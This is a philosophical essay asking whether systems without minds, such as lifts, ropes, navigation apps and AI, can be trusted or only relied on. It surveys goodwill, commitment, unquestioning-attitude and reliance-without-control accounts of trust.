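# Whether systems without minds can be trusted, and what would justify relying on them

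## What the question means by trust, reliance, sentience and agency

People depend on things that have no minds. Someone leaving for work takes a lift down from the ninth floor, follows a navigation app through unfamiliar streets, and pays for lunch from a balance that exists only as an entry in her bank's ledger. A falling lift could kill her, and an error in the ledger could wipe out her savings. She has never inspected either and would probably not know what to look for. She would also find it hard to opt out. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, doubts that most people could supply even their own food, clothes and clean water without systems that others build and maintain. What, if anything, entitles her to depend on these systems?

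Philosophical work on trust mostly concerns one person trusting another, and Simpson credits Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with starting the modern debate. Philosophers have since written about trust in institutions, governments, science and robots, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most would count these as trust only if they share important features with trust between people. Everyday English is little help in deciding whether relying on a lift counts as trust. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that people can sensibly say they trust their scale or rely on their cardiologist. Philosophers therefore use narrower definitions in this debate.

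### Reliance and reliability

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as expected, so that one is worse off if it does not. Zanotti and colleagues take their version of this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who applies it to people, artefacts and natural processes. People rely on seat belts and home heating, for example. The University of St Andrews, summarising the work of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, gives much the same definition, with bus timetables, chairs and close relatives as examples.

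Reliance in this sense does not require confidence. Richard Holton, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows here, holds that to rely on an event, a person need only work it into her plans, even if she doubts it will happen. Faulkner imagines someone chased to the edge of a chasm, where the only way across is a branch that may well snap. She relies on the branch when she puts her weight on it, though she has no confidence that it will hold.

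To rely on something is to act, so the reasons for relying are practical. According to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, the main difference between reliance and trust is that people rely on something when doing so is worthwhile, but they do not trust for that reason. A large enough bribe might get someone to climb out onto a tree branch without making her believe it will hold.

Reliability, by contrast, is a property of the thing relied on. It is the probability that a system performs its function correctly under stated conditions, so a claim about reliability covers only those conditions. A lift certified for eight passengers is not certified for fourteen, and a navigation app that works well with this month's maps may fail with maps three years old. Reliability also comes in degrees. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare a program that identifies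 cancerous moles with about 95 per cent accuracy with one that manages about 35. They call the first more reliable, but add that accuracy may not be the only thing that counts. People can rely on something unreliable, as the fugitive may be doing, or refuse to rely on something very reliable, as many nervous flyers do.

### Trust and the "extra factor"

Trust is an attitude that someone takes towards another, and trustworthiness is the property in the other that makes trust fitting. Often one exists without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she did not deserve it. Prejudice, conversely, leads people to withhold trust from someone who has earned it. Trust is also usually limited to a task. Trusting a neighbour to water the plants does not commit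 someone to trusting him with the children.

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Hawley puts it. Her phrase has become the common formula, and Durán and Pozzi build their survey of the field around it. Philosophers disagree about what the factor is. Baier proposed the trusted person's goodwill, Russell Hardin that person's own interest in keeping the relationship going, and Hawley a commitment that person has made. On any of these views, a trustworthy person must be reliable and also have the relevant goodwill, interest or commitment.

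Baier identifies the extra factor by how people react when things go wrong. A person who merely relied can be disappointed, whereas one who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Hawley makes the same point with a shelf that gives way under a vase, where disappointment is fitting but a sense of betrayal is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example.

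Baier also describes how people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may still have to shop there. They can rely on the new security guard to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, without assuming that anyone has goodwill toward them.

The contrast between disappointment and betrayal is a useful guide, but it depends on judgements about which feelings are appropriate, and those judgements vary. Durán and Pozzi treat talk of a trustworthy car as figurative. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, takes climbers literally when they say that a rope betrayed them. The test is also hard to apply to some cases of trust between people. Parents sometimes leave the house to teenagers whom they half expect to abuse the privilege, hoping that the gesture will make them more responsible.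 Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the teenagers do abuse the privilege, the parents have arguably not been betrayed, since they half expected it.

Some accounts of trust have no moral element. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust something is just to rely on it because one judges the risk to be low. The passenger in the lift then trusts it, but the distinction between trust and reliance is lost. Faulkner keeps a distinction by recognising two kinds of trust. What he calls predictive trust is reliance together with a belief that things will work out, so one can trust a branch in this sense if one thinks it will hold. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason, and only a breach of this kind of trust amounts to betrayal. Simpson denies that "trust" names any single attitude,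 because speakers keep extending the word to new uses. If he is right, whether the passenger trusts the lift depends on which kind of trust is meant.

### Feelings, goals and minds

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or relief. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing among actions. A healthy adult has both and a lift has neither, but having one does not imply having the other. A chess engine compares possible moves and selects those that bring it nearer to winning, so it has agency in this thin sense, yet on most views it feels nothing. A newborn baby feels hunger and comfort but can plan very little.

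Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a study in which volunteers compared pairs of characters, including a frog, a baby, an adult woman, a robot and God. The volunteers' answers fell along two scales, which the researchers called agency and experience. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) reported that this overturned the idea that people rank minds along one scale. Theriault and Young (2014) illustrate the difference with a robot and a baby. People may credit a robot with complex goals but hardly with fear or pain, and they may do the reverse for a baby. According to Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception*, volunteers thought that characters high in agency deserved punishment for misdeeds, and they most wanted to avoid hurting those high in experience.

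The study measured what people attribute to robots and babies, so it is not evidence of what robots feel. But it shows why "mindless" is ambiguous. Someone who says a robot has no mind may mean only that it has no feelings, while accepting that it pursues goals.

Many arguments about trust depend more on goals and motives than on feelings. Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that machinery can be relied on, "but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She required an agent to have a will, and she counted firms and government bodies as having one, although a firm does not feel pain. A chess engine has agency in the sense that it steers towards a won position, but it has no goodwill towards its opponent and has made no commitment to anyone. People who argue that only agents can be trusted usually mean agents with motives or obligations towards the person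 who trusts them. Zanotti and colleagues assume that current AI systems lack these, but leave open whether future systems might have them.

### What "non-supernatural" excludes

The question covers only non-supernatural systems, so it excludes any trustee whose goodness or power is guaranteed by something outside nature, most obviously God. A believer who holds that God is perfectly good and cannot fail has a reason for confidence that no engineer can offer. Baier remarks that Thomas Aquinas and other Christian moralists were among the few great philosophers to discuss trust, which they did in praising faith and hope.

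The contrast lies in what supports the expectation, not in feelings. Bower reports that the volunteers in the 2007 study saw God as having much agency and little experience, a profile fairly close to the robot's. The expectation that a lift will work rests only on the strength of its cables, the competence of its designers and inspectors, and its past trips, all of which are fallible and can be investigated.

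The lack of a guarantee does not by itself rule out trusting the lift. Trust involves risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if others were guaranteed to do what we count on them to do, nobody would need to trust them.

### Three questions in one

Whether people can trust systems without minds involves three questions: whether "trust" is the right word for their attitude, whether their dependence is reasonable, and what evidence would show that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes several senses of "warranted" trust. Trust is plausible when the conditions for having it exist, justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trustee is trustworthy.

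Deciding that the word "trust" does not apply to machines leaves the other two matters open. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues, who disagree with him, take his objection to be that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers have no colour. If Metzinger is right and his point extends to lifts, a passenger should not feel betrayed if the brakes fail, but the brakes are as good as they were before and she has no new reason to take the stairs. Deciding that the word does apply would settle just as little, since it fitted the attitude of Alemi's patients.

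Reliability, the stakes and the alternatives all determine whether dependence is reasonable. Let p be the probability that the branch over the chasm holds, G the value of getting across, L the loss from a fall, and A the value of staying put. On a simple expected-value rule, crossing makes sense when pG − (1 − p)L > A, or equivalently, when p > (A + L)/(G + L).

As an invented example, suppose that for a hiker who would merely save a few minutes, G is 1, L is 10,000 and A is zero. She should cross only if the probability p that the branch will hold is above 99.99 per cent. For the fugitive, staying put means capture, so suppose A is −9,000, with G and L unchanged. Her threshold drops to about 10 per cent. The branch and the evidence about it are the same in both cases, yet it may be reasonable for one of them to cross and foolish for the other. They can learn p from the evidence, but not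 how much a fall or a capture matters.

The questions overlap in one respect, because goodwill and commitment, where they exist, are evidence about future conduct. Simpson argues that trust can be a more stable basis for relying on people than threats or deceit, because someone who accepts another's trust has a reason to come through that changing circumstances do not easily override. A friend who has promised a lift to the airport will look for another route when the bridge is shut. A navigation app has made no such promise, and if its map data do not include the closure, it will send the driver to the bridge. Her grounds for relying on it in such conditions must be of another kind, such as its record on days when roads closed without notice.

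## The argument that only agents can be trusted

Most philosophers who write about trust would say that the passenger relies on the lift but does not trust it. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Trust is an attitude whose object can betray the person who holds it.
2. Only something capable of goodwill, commitment or responsibility can betray anyone.
3. Machines are capable of none of these.
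4. Therefore people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

People say they trust their phones, and many presumably mean it, so the "cannot" in the argument's last step needs explaining. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, calls something "trust-apt" if judgements of trust and distrust can correctly apply to it. A swindler is trust-apt, although it is a mistake to trust him. According to the argument, a lift is not trust-apt, so someone who says she trusts it is either speaking figuratively or crediting it with capacities it lacks.

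### What trust adds to reliance

The second step lists several capacities because philosophers disagree about which one matters. For Baier it is goodwill. As a first approximation, she defines trust as accepting that another person could bear us ill will, or too little goodwill, without expecting them to. Depending on someone's psychology is not enough for trust. A comedian depends on his audience's reactions and a blackmailer on his victim's, but Baier counts neither as trust.

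Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on goodwill too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the trickster counts on his victim's goodwill to get money out of her, but he does not trust her. Holton's own account, from 1994, concerns the truster's stance. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that taking the "participant stance" towards someone means treating her as a person who can act freely and can deserve praise or blame. Anyone who trusts from this stance is ready to feel betrayed. People take an "objective stance" towards things. Parents may resent a babysitter who falls asleep, for instance, but if the baby monitor cuts out, they will look for new batteries.

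Karen Jones (1996) kept goodwill but added the expectation that the trusted person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. This helps explain why trust can be unwelcome. Few people mind an acquaintance thinking well of them, but they may well mind him counting on them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the right sort of motive with a woman who stays faithful because an affair would hurt her partner, not because she would have to find somewhere else to live. Jones later gave up the appeal to goodwill, fearing that a broad enough definition would make it "a meaningless catchall", but she still explains trust by responsiveness.

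Hawley bases trust on commitments rather than motives. In an example from her 2014 paper, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague regularly eats the leftovers. She relies on him but does not trust him, since on Hawley's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, trust requires a commitment and he has made none. In a second version, the two enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring the next day, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. Commitments in Hawley's sense can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and some come with a job. She holds that to be trustworthy in some respect, one need only act in accordance with one's commitment.

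A lift fails all of these tests, but the accounts disagree about what else can be trusted. A dog has feelings and is often fond of its owner, which looks like a kind of goodwill. Yet Ryan thinks a dog that tears up the sofa can no more betray someone than a computer that will not start or a lift that is out of order. A company feels nothing, but it can commit itself by signing a contract. So sentience may be necessary for goodwill, but it is not obviously necessary for commitment, and it is not sufficient for responsibility.

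### Ryan's case against trusting AI

Ryan was responding to the European expert group, which held that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He tests AI against three kinds of account of trust, which he calls rational, affective and normative. All three require the truster to be confident in the other party, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its actions. AI can meet these conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home and correctly believe it is competent, and she is vulnerable to its mistakes.

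The rational account treats trust as a prediction and requires nothing more. Chen (2021) states it as a threshold in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*. Let m be the probability the truster assigns to the system doing what she needs, and n the lowest probability at which she will take the risk. She trusts the system when m ≥ n. AI can pass this test, but Ryan objects that the test describes reliance rather than trust.

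The affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, requires the trustee to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the trust placed in it. Engineers can program a system to imitate emotional reactions, but in Ryan's view the system still feels nothing, so its decisions do not matter to it and it cannot care about the person who depends on it.

The normative account concerns what the trustee ought to do. It requires a trustee who understands what others expect of her, can decide whether to do it, and is open to blame if she fails. Ryan imagines that a friend asks him to keep a secret, then reveals that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Telling the police would break the friend's trust but would be justified, and a trustee has to be able to see that. Ryan's example of a machine that falls short is "Johnny Bot", a robot chauffeur imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani.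 The robot will not drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife needs to reach a hospital. Tavani says that he would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it unable to do anything else.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, but the argument does not depend on their narrow range of abilities. If his reasoning is sound, it also applies to the general-purpose assistants that have since become common, as long as they feel nothing and cannot bear responsibility.

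### Whether a good prediction amounts to trust

Ryan rejects the rational account partly because of a case he takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may consider him reliable but not trustworthy, and if he started to mistreat them, he would disappoint them without betraying them. Ryan argues that they can still trust him on the rational account, which bases trust only on past behavior.

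A defender of the rational account can reply that predictions can draw on motives as well as past behaviour. Suppose the sexist employer behaves properly 99 per cent of the time when he expects misconduct to be caught and 50 per cent of the time when he does not, and that he expects to get away with misconduct on one occasion in ten. The probability that he behaves properly on a given occasion is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94 per cent. A well-meaning but absent-minded employer might manage 97 per cent whether or not anyone is watching. Someone who had seen the two men only when others were watching would rank the sexist one higher, but she would rank him lower if she also knew their motives. If her threshold for trust were 95 per cent, she would then trust only the well-meaning one. So the rational account can explain why the women are wary of the sexist employer, as long as they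 count his motives as evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different sexist employer, in an example first used against Hardin's view that trustworthiness is a matter of self-interest. This man treats women well because he wants to keep them around as objects of his sexual daydreams. Even if his conduct never slipped, the women would deny that he was trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. This version is harder for the rational account to answer, because the objection to him does not depend on any doubt about what he will do.

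Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that people sometimes trust those with poor records. Ryan's examples are amnesties and peace treaties between parties who have broken their word before. But the parties to a treaty may simply be relying on each other, without much confidence, because the alternative is worse. O'Neill also observes, more persuasively, that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to trust the same people.

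The example of the second employer gives good reason to think that trust between people involves more than prediction. Whether to call a confident prediction about a machine "trust" as well is a separate question, and partly one about words. Faulkner is willing to call it predictive trust.

### Whether trust requires the possibility of betrayal

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry states the first premise: "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust." This premise can be read in two ways. In *Betraying Trust*, O'Neil (2017) observes that when philosophers say trust can be betrayed, they usually mean that trust disposes people to feel betrayed. A more straightforward reading is that others can actually betray trust, as they can betray friendship.

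If the premise is about feelings, it does not exclude machines, because people have such feelings about them too. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often hold robots to standards of conduct, and that their emotional reactions when a robot falls short can resemble those to a breach of trust by another person. The paper also notes that many of these experiments use scripted scenarios, often shown as online videos, so people may react differently in ordinary life.

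If the premise is about actual betrayal, it excludes machines, but then anyone who thinks people trust ladders will reject it. Defenders usually answer that the feeling of betrayal has to be fitting. But we can't decide whether it is fitting to feel betrayed by a satnav without already knowing whether a satnav owes its user anything, which the test was supposed to help settle.

Wacquez and colleagues also say that a robot can disappoint but cannot betray, because betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm. This condition is too strict. Ryan describes a friend who blurts out a secret when drunk, and it seems natural to feel betrayed by him even though he meant no harm. A weaker condition, that the betrayer failed to meet an obligation, fits this case better and still excludes the robot.

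Several philosophers have doubted the premise. Tallant (2019) argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* that people do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, and that this is a problem for the usual view. Coliva (2025) describes in *Hinge trust* a basic form of trust that people have in objects as well as in one another. Nguyen defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, which one can take towards a rope. Even Holton, in later work with Jacopo Domenicucci, placed less emphasis on betrayal than he had before. Therapeutic trust, as with the parents and their teenagers, is another apparent exception.

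Defenders can answer some of these objections. The teenagers are an unusual case, and a general account of trust may survive a few exceptions. Tallant's ladder example supports trust in machines less than it first appears to, because on Viehoff's reading Tallant thinks that people who trust ladders mistakenly treat them as agents. Defenders can also point out that someone can betray another person while doing exactly what was asked. Suppose a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat, secretly resolves not to bother, forgets both the promise and the resolution, and then feeds the cat because it is crying at his door. If his neighbour learned all this, she might well feel betrayed even though the cat was fed. An automatic feeder that dispenses the food on time cannot betray her in this way.

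Trust between people therefore involves something that has no counterpart in dealings with machines, but this does not mean people have only one attitude towards machines. Viehoff notes that it makes sense to say "I rely on x, but I wouldn't trust x" of a tipsy friend who is the only way home, and equally of a shaky bridge that is the only escape from a tiger. Someone who says this of the bridge is distinguishing reliance from trust, and since a bridge cannot betray anyone, the distinction cannot be about betrayal.

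### Whether norms apply to machines

The third premise faces a different difficulty because people hold machines to standards. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes expecting that someone will do something from expecting it of her. Chen treats the second kind of expectation as necessary for trust, on the view that separates trust from mere reliance. A driver predicts that her brakes will work and also thinks that they ought to. Brakes that fail are defective, but a branch that snaps under a climber is not, because holding climbers is not its function.

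Philip Nickel bases his account of trust on expectations like the driver's. As Viehoff describes Nickel's 2022 proposal, people trust something when they give it discretion over a thing they value, predict that it will do its job and hold that it ought to. A doctor can therefore literally trust a diagnostic system, but if it fails, Nickel blames the designer. Something similar seems to happen in practice when people expect something of an app but hold the company responsible. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis cite a news report about an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps routed them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them.

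Chen argues that the idea of trusting AI is harder to dismiss because people increasingly depend on it and because its states, like human mental states, can be about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality. A chess program's intentionality is "derived", because its states are about chess only as a result of how people designed and use it. Chen also cites Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes, who wrote in 2010 about the growing tendency to describe machines in terms of choice and agency. But Chen accepts that dependence alone is not enough, because people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them.

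Defenders of the argument can accept all of this and still keep their third premise, because "ought" has more than one use. A brake ought to stop the car in the sense that this is what counts as its working properly, whereas a mechanic who ought to have checked the brake had an obligation and deserves blame for neglecting it. Derived intentionality gives the brake a purpose but no obligation to anyone. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis add that AI systems carry out instructions and cannot be under an obligation to act in their users' best interests. They demand more than Hawley did, since the man with the lunch had only committed himself to bringing some food, but a brake cannot commit itself to anything.

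The reply succeeds, but it shows that betrayal and mere disappointment are not the only possibilities. A driver whose new brakes fail has more to complain of than someone caught in a storm, because the brakes fell short of a standard she was entitled to expect. Many writers would say that any trust she had was in the people who made the brakes.

### Ryan's practical reasons

Ryan thinks it matters what people call their attitude to AI, because calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, encourages them to anthropomorphise machines, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the technology. He says least about the first harm, and it is not obvious why trusting a satnav would make someone value her friends' loyalty less.

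Stamatiou and Karakonstantis provide more evidence that people anthropomorphise machines. They report that companies design voice assistants to promote intimacy with their users, and that users tend to call the popular ones "she". But they see talk of trust largely as a consequence of this design. If they are right, persuading people to say "reliable" instead would leave the design, which is the main cause, in place.

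The most serious worry is about responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to deserve the blame for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could not excuse a crash by pointing out that its self-driving system made the decision, and he fears that calling the system trustworthy would make such excuses easier. That could happen, but it doesn't have to, since Nickel combines trust in the system with blame for its designer. Ryan argues from principle, but whether calling a system trustworthy changes whom people blame is an empirical question.

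Viehoff points out a drawback of the view that only agents are trust-apt: if it is right, people cannot properly distrust a machine either. Hawley's account has this consequence because it explains both trust and distrust by commitments, although *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* argues against her treatment of both. The drawback may be small, since "unsafe" and "unreliable" are serious enough complaints. Viehoff thinks that if everyone shared the same concept of trust, it would not matter whether it covered machines. In practice people use different concepts, and he finds the familiar arguments against the wider one, which includes machines, indecisive. Ryan's practical reasons concern what people should say, so they could all be sound even if the four-step argument failed.

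### What the argument implies about relying on machines

Ryan recommends replacing the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He does not conclude that people should avoid AI, or even distrust it. He treats a system's competence as mainly a technical matter, and the argument does not cover how often self-driving cars crash, or on which roads and in what weather.

The qualities that machines lack, such as goodwill and the ability to make promises, are also not enough to make it reasonable to rely on a person. Ryan describes a friend who sincerely promises to climb Everest with him but is nowhere near fit enough. A climber who relied on this friend because of his goodwill and his promise would risk her life. She might have excellent reasons to rely on her oxygen regulator, even though it has no goodwill and can't promise anything.

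The argument is right about one practical difference. Viehoff, drawing on the work of Pepijn Al, notes that trusting people can motivate them, which is not true of artefacts. If the climber tells her partner that she is counting on him, he may train harder or check the ropes again. Trusting the regulator will not make it less likely to freeze, so she has to test it in the cold before she leaves or carry a spare.

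## Accounts on which objects can be trusted

Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. The object of trust can be a doctor, a rope or the ground. If a climber tests her oxygen regulator in the cold and then puts it out of her mind on the mountain, Nguyen would say that she literally trusts it.

He thinks the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hawley describe another form of trust, and he does not want to replace them. Someone may trust her husband in both ways, but the pavement only in the unquestioning way.

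### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen holds that a person can rely on the ground without trusting it. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since he puts his weight on it, but he doesn't trust it, because he examines it before each step. On Nguyen's account, he does trust the ground when he walks on a pavement while thinking about other things.

Climbers show the same difference. A novice halfway up a wall already depends on her rope, and she may have read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she keeps going over the reasons to believe it. An experienced climber does not think about the rope and can give the climb her full attention. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner advises novices to jump off just above the last anchor repeatedly until falling bores them, and then to do it from a little higher. The novice had good evidence before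 her first jump, and the practice lets her stop going back to it.

Nguyen analyses trust as a pair of dispositions. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold, and to deflect doubts about accepting this. Dispositions vary in strength, so trust comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. Someone who trusts a friend on film trivia may still question one claim about the cast of an old Japanese film. Trust can also coexist with general doubts. A psychologist who studies the failings of memory still trusts her own if she turns up for her doctor's appointment at the time she remembers.

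On this view, distrust is an attitude of active questioning, like that of someone walking on ice. There is also a neutral state between trust and distrust. A hiker on an ordinary path, for example, neither looks for trouble nor resists thinking about it.

Nguyen's best evidence is a car crash in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he no longer trusted other drivers. He still relied on them, and his opinion of their goodwill hadn't changed, but he could no longer stop worrying. If trusting drivers were only a matter of relying on them and believing in their goodwill, he would still have trusted them after the crash. This example is stronger than the ones about ropes, because nobody denies that people can trust other drivers. Defenders of the older accounts can reply that Jones originally described trust as a feeling of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence,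 and that feelings can change even when judgements don't.

### Why a finite mind needs it

People cannot think about everything at once, and Nguyen builds on two accounts of how they cope. Michael Bratman observed that someone who has decided where to eat tonight does not reconsider whenever her appetite shifts slightly, though she does if the restaurant catches fire. Holton added that people make resolutions when they expect temptation, and that a resolution includes an intention not to be deflected. Nguyen thinks trust does a similar job for things outside the person, giving her fixed points to plan around.

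His online calendar is one of these. When it shows a meeting, he goes, and when it shows nothing, he assumes he is free. If he checked every entry against the emails behind it, the calendar would save him very little. He treats his memory the same way. No one can hold a long piece of reasoning in mind all at once, so a person has to accept her earlier conclusions without working through them again.

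The argument shows that people must leave some things unquestioned, but not which ones. A calendar that dropped one appointment in five would save its owner as much thought as a reliable one.

### How an object could betray someone

Nguyen accepts Baier's idea that talk of betrayal is a sign of trust, so he has to explain how such talk could apply to an object. He quotes a survivor of a 6.6-magnitude earthquake who wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". Many philosophers find such talk odd, and he attributes this partly to their "pretty cushy lives". He does not claim that the ground did anything wrong.

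Nguyen's model is the way people react when parts of themselves fail. Someone whose memory starts to go may feel betrayed by it, although it never promised her anything and bears her no goodwill, because she had built it into everything she did and it no longer works as part of her. Nguyen calls the underlying attitude the "integrative stance" and contrasts it with Holton's participant stance. People take it towards their hands and memories, their teammates, and tools they use without thinking. This stance would explain why a driver reacts more sharply when her steering fails than when a shelf collapses, and why farmers are disappointed by bad weather but seldom feel betrayed by it.

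The shelf is a difficult case for Nguyen, though. Someone who has kept books on it for ten years does not question whether it will hold them, so she seems to trust it on his definition. Yet he says that its collapse would leave her only "deeply annoyed". He can reply that a failure of trust does not always feel like betrayal. But then the feeling of betrayal depends on how closely a thing is built into someone's activity, and a person can leave a thing unquestioned without building it in at all. Nguyen acknowledges that this part of his theory is tentative. He is confident that the unquestioning attitude exists, but much less confident about the details.

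### Agential gullibility

Gullibility usually means believing people who do not deserve it. Nguyen describes another kind, agential gullibility, which is being too quick to make outside things part of one's own thinking and acting. It is a broader fault than automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, because it can affect what people want as well as what they believe.

His example is the fitness tracker. A Fitbit gives its wearer daily scores and rankings, which encourage her to exercise for the sake of the numbers. Even if every step count is correct, she may end up walking for a score when she used to walk for pleasure, without having decided to change. Evidence that the device counts steps accurately would not reveal this risk.

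Complicated systems add a further risk because they can change without their users noticing. Nguyen notes that Google Search draws on modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, that those modules use others, and that their makers keep revising them. Someone who lets the order of the results direct her attention has delegated part of her thinking to a process that may work differently next month. On a smaller scale, Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is in the shop buys what is on it without checking. This saves time, but it also means they would buy anything listed by mistake. Nguyen thinks people should be slower to enter into such arrangements, but not that they should give them up.

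### Trust as reliance without control

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, arrive at a similar idea by a different route. Their central notion is control, by which they mean collecting and processing further information about whether someone or something is up to the job. They distinguish three forms of trust:

- Simple trust is willingness to rely on something without control.
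- Reflective trust is the belief that it has properties that give one good reason to rely on it without control.
- Paradigmatic trust combines the two.

A commuter who follows her navigation app without ever wondering how good it is has simple trust. An engineer who has read the test results and thinks well of the app, but checks every route against a map, has only reflective trust. Neither form requires the app to have motives. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) object to the assumption that trust must describe relations between humans. They are replying to the philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who doubts that medical AI is a proper object of trust.

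Simple trust requires less than Nguyen's attitude does. A nervous flyer who boards without looking up the airline's safety record is relying without control, so she has simple trust. But she may spend the whole flight wondering whether the plane is safe, and Nguyen would then say that she does not trust it. Both accounts have trouble with people who seem to trust and monitor at the same time, as in cases the philosopher Emma Gordon has described.

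Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that we stop defining trust as reliance plus an extra factor, and stop looking for goodwill or commitments in machines. He would use "trust" as a measure of how someone relies. On this view, which he takes from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, all reliance involves some trust. The less a person monitors a system, or the more confident she is in it, the more she trusts it.

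Ferrario thinks people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. He illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. It is efficient if he does this without wasting time and effort. But Bob pores over the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface, while other doctors, who trust the system more, do equally well with far less trouble. Reliance is calibrated if it results from a correct assessment of what the system can do. Bob's checking lowers his trust for now, but what he learns from it may justify less checking later.

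This proposal has the advantage of making trust measurable. Researchers can record how often doctors follow good and bad predictions and how long they spend checking them, whereas existing studies measure trust in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Ferrario admits that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

On a straightforward reading, the measure also implies that someone trusts a system less when she has more to lose, even if her confidence and her checking stay the same. This is because Ferrario follows earlier work with Loi and Viganò in which trust rises with the expected gain, net of possible losses. Suppose she thinks the system is 99 per cent likely to succeed and success is worth 10 to her. If she would lose 100 from failure, her expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. If she would lose 900, it is 0.9. The implication is odd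 because most people would say that leaving the system unchecked with so much more to lose shows greater trust.

### Viehoff's four functions

Viehoff doubts that intuitions about ropes and phones will settle which account is right. He treats the matter as one of "conceptual engineering", which means asking what concept of trust it would be best to have. A good one, he proposes, should do four things:

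1. Distinguish trust from mere reliance.
2. Help explain why it can be rational to trust and how people come to cooperate.
3. Account for the emotions people feel when trust fails.
4. Make sense of distrust as well as trust.

Trust can still be distinguished from reliance when the concept covers objects, but the distinction is a different one. Jones distinguishes those who may respond to being counted on from those who will not, while Nguyen distinguishes what a person still watches from what she has stopped watching. Viehoff thinks both distinctions are worth knowing. The wider concept works less well for relations between people, since Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they set their clocks by him without thinking.

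Viehoff finds that neither kind of account clearly explains more than the other. Accounts that limit trust to agents explain cooperation better, because people often act well when they know that someone is counting on them. The wider concept explains how people get more done by handing tasks over to tools and to one another. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, insists that trust has a particular function that is missing from dealings with AI, but Viehoff denies that motivating the other party is the only function that matters.

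The emotions involved in trust between people only partly carry over to objects. Viehoff points out that trust between people can fail without causing feelings as strong as betrayal. He is merely annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online meeting does not turn up. He suggests that all failures of trust involve surprise, the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation, which a violinist also feels when her bow breaks in mid-concert. But surprise does not distinguish failures of trust from other failed expectations. Someone who bets on a strong favourite is surprised when it loses, whether or not she trusted the horse.

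Distrust is the easiest notion to extend to objects. On the wider concept of trust, people distrust a machine when they keep questioning whether it will perform, even if they have to use it.

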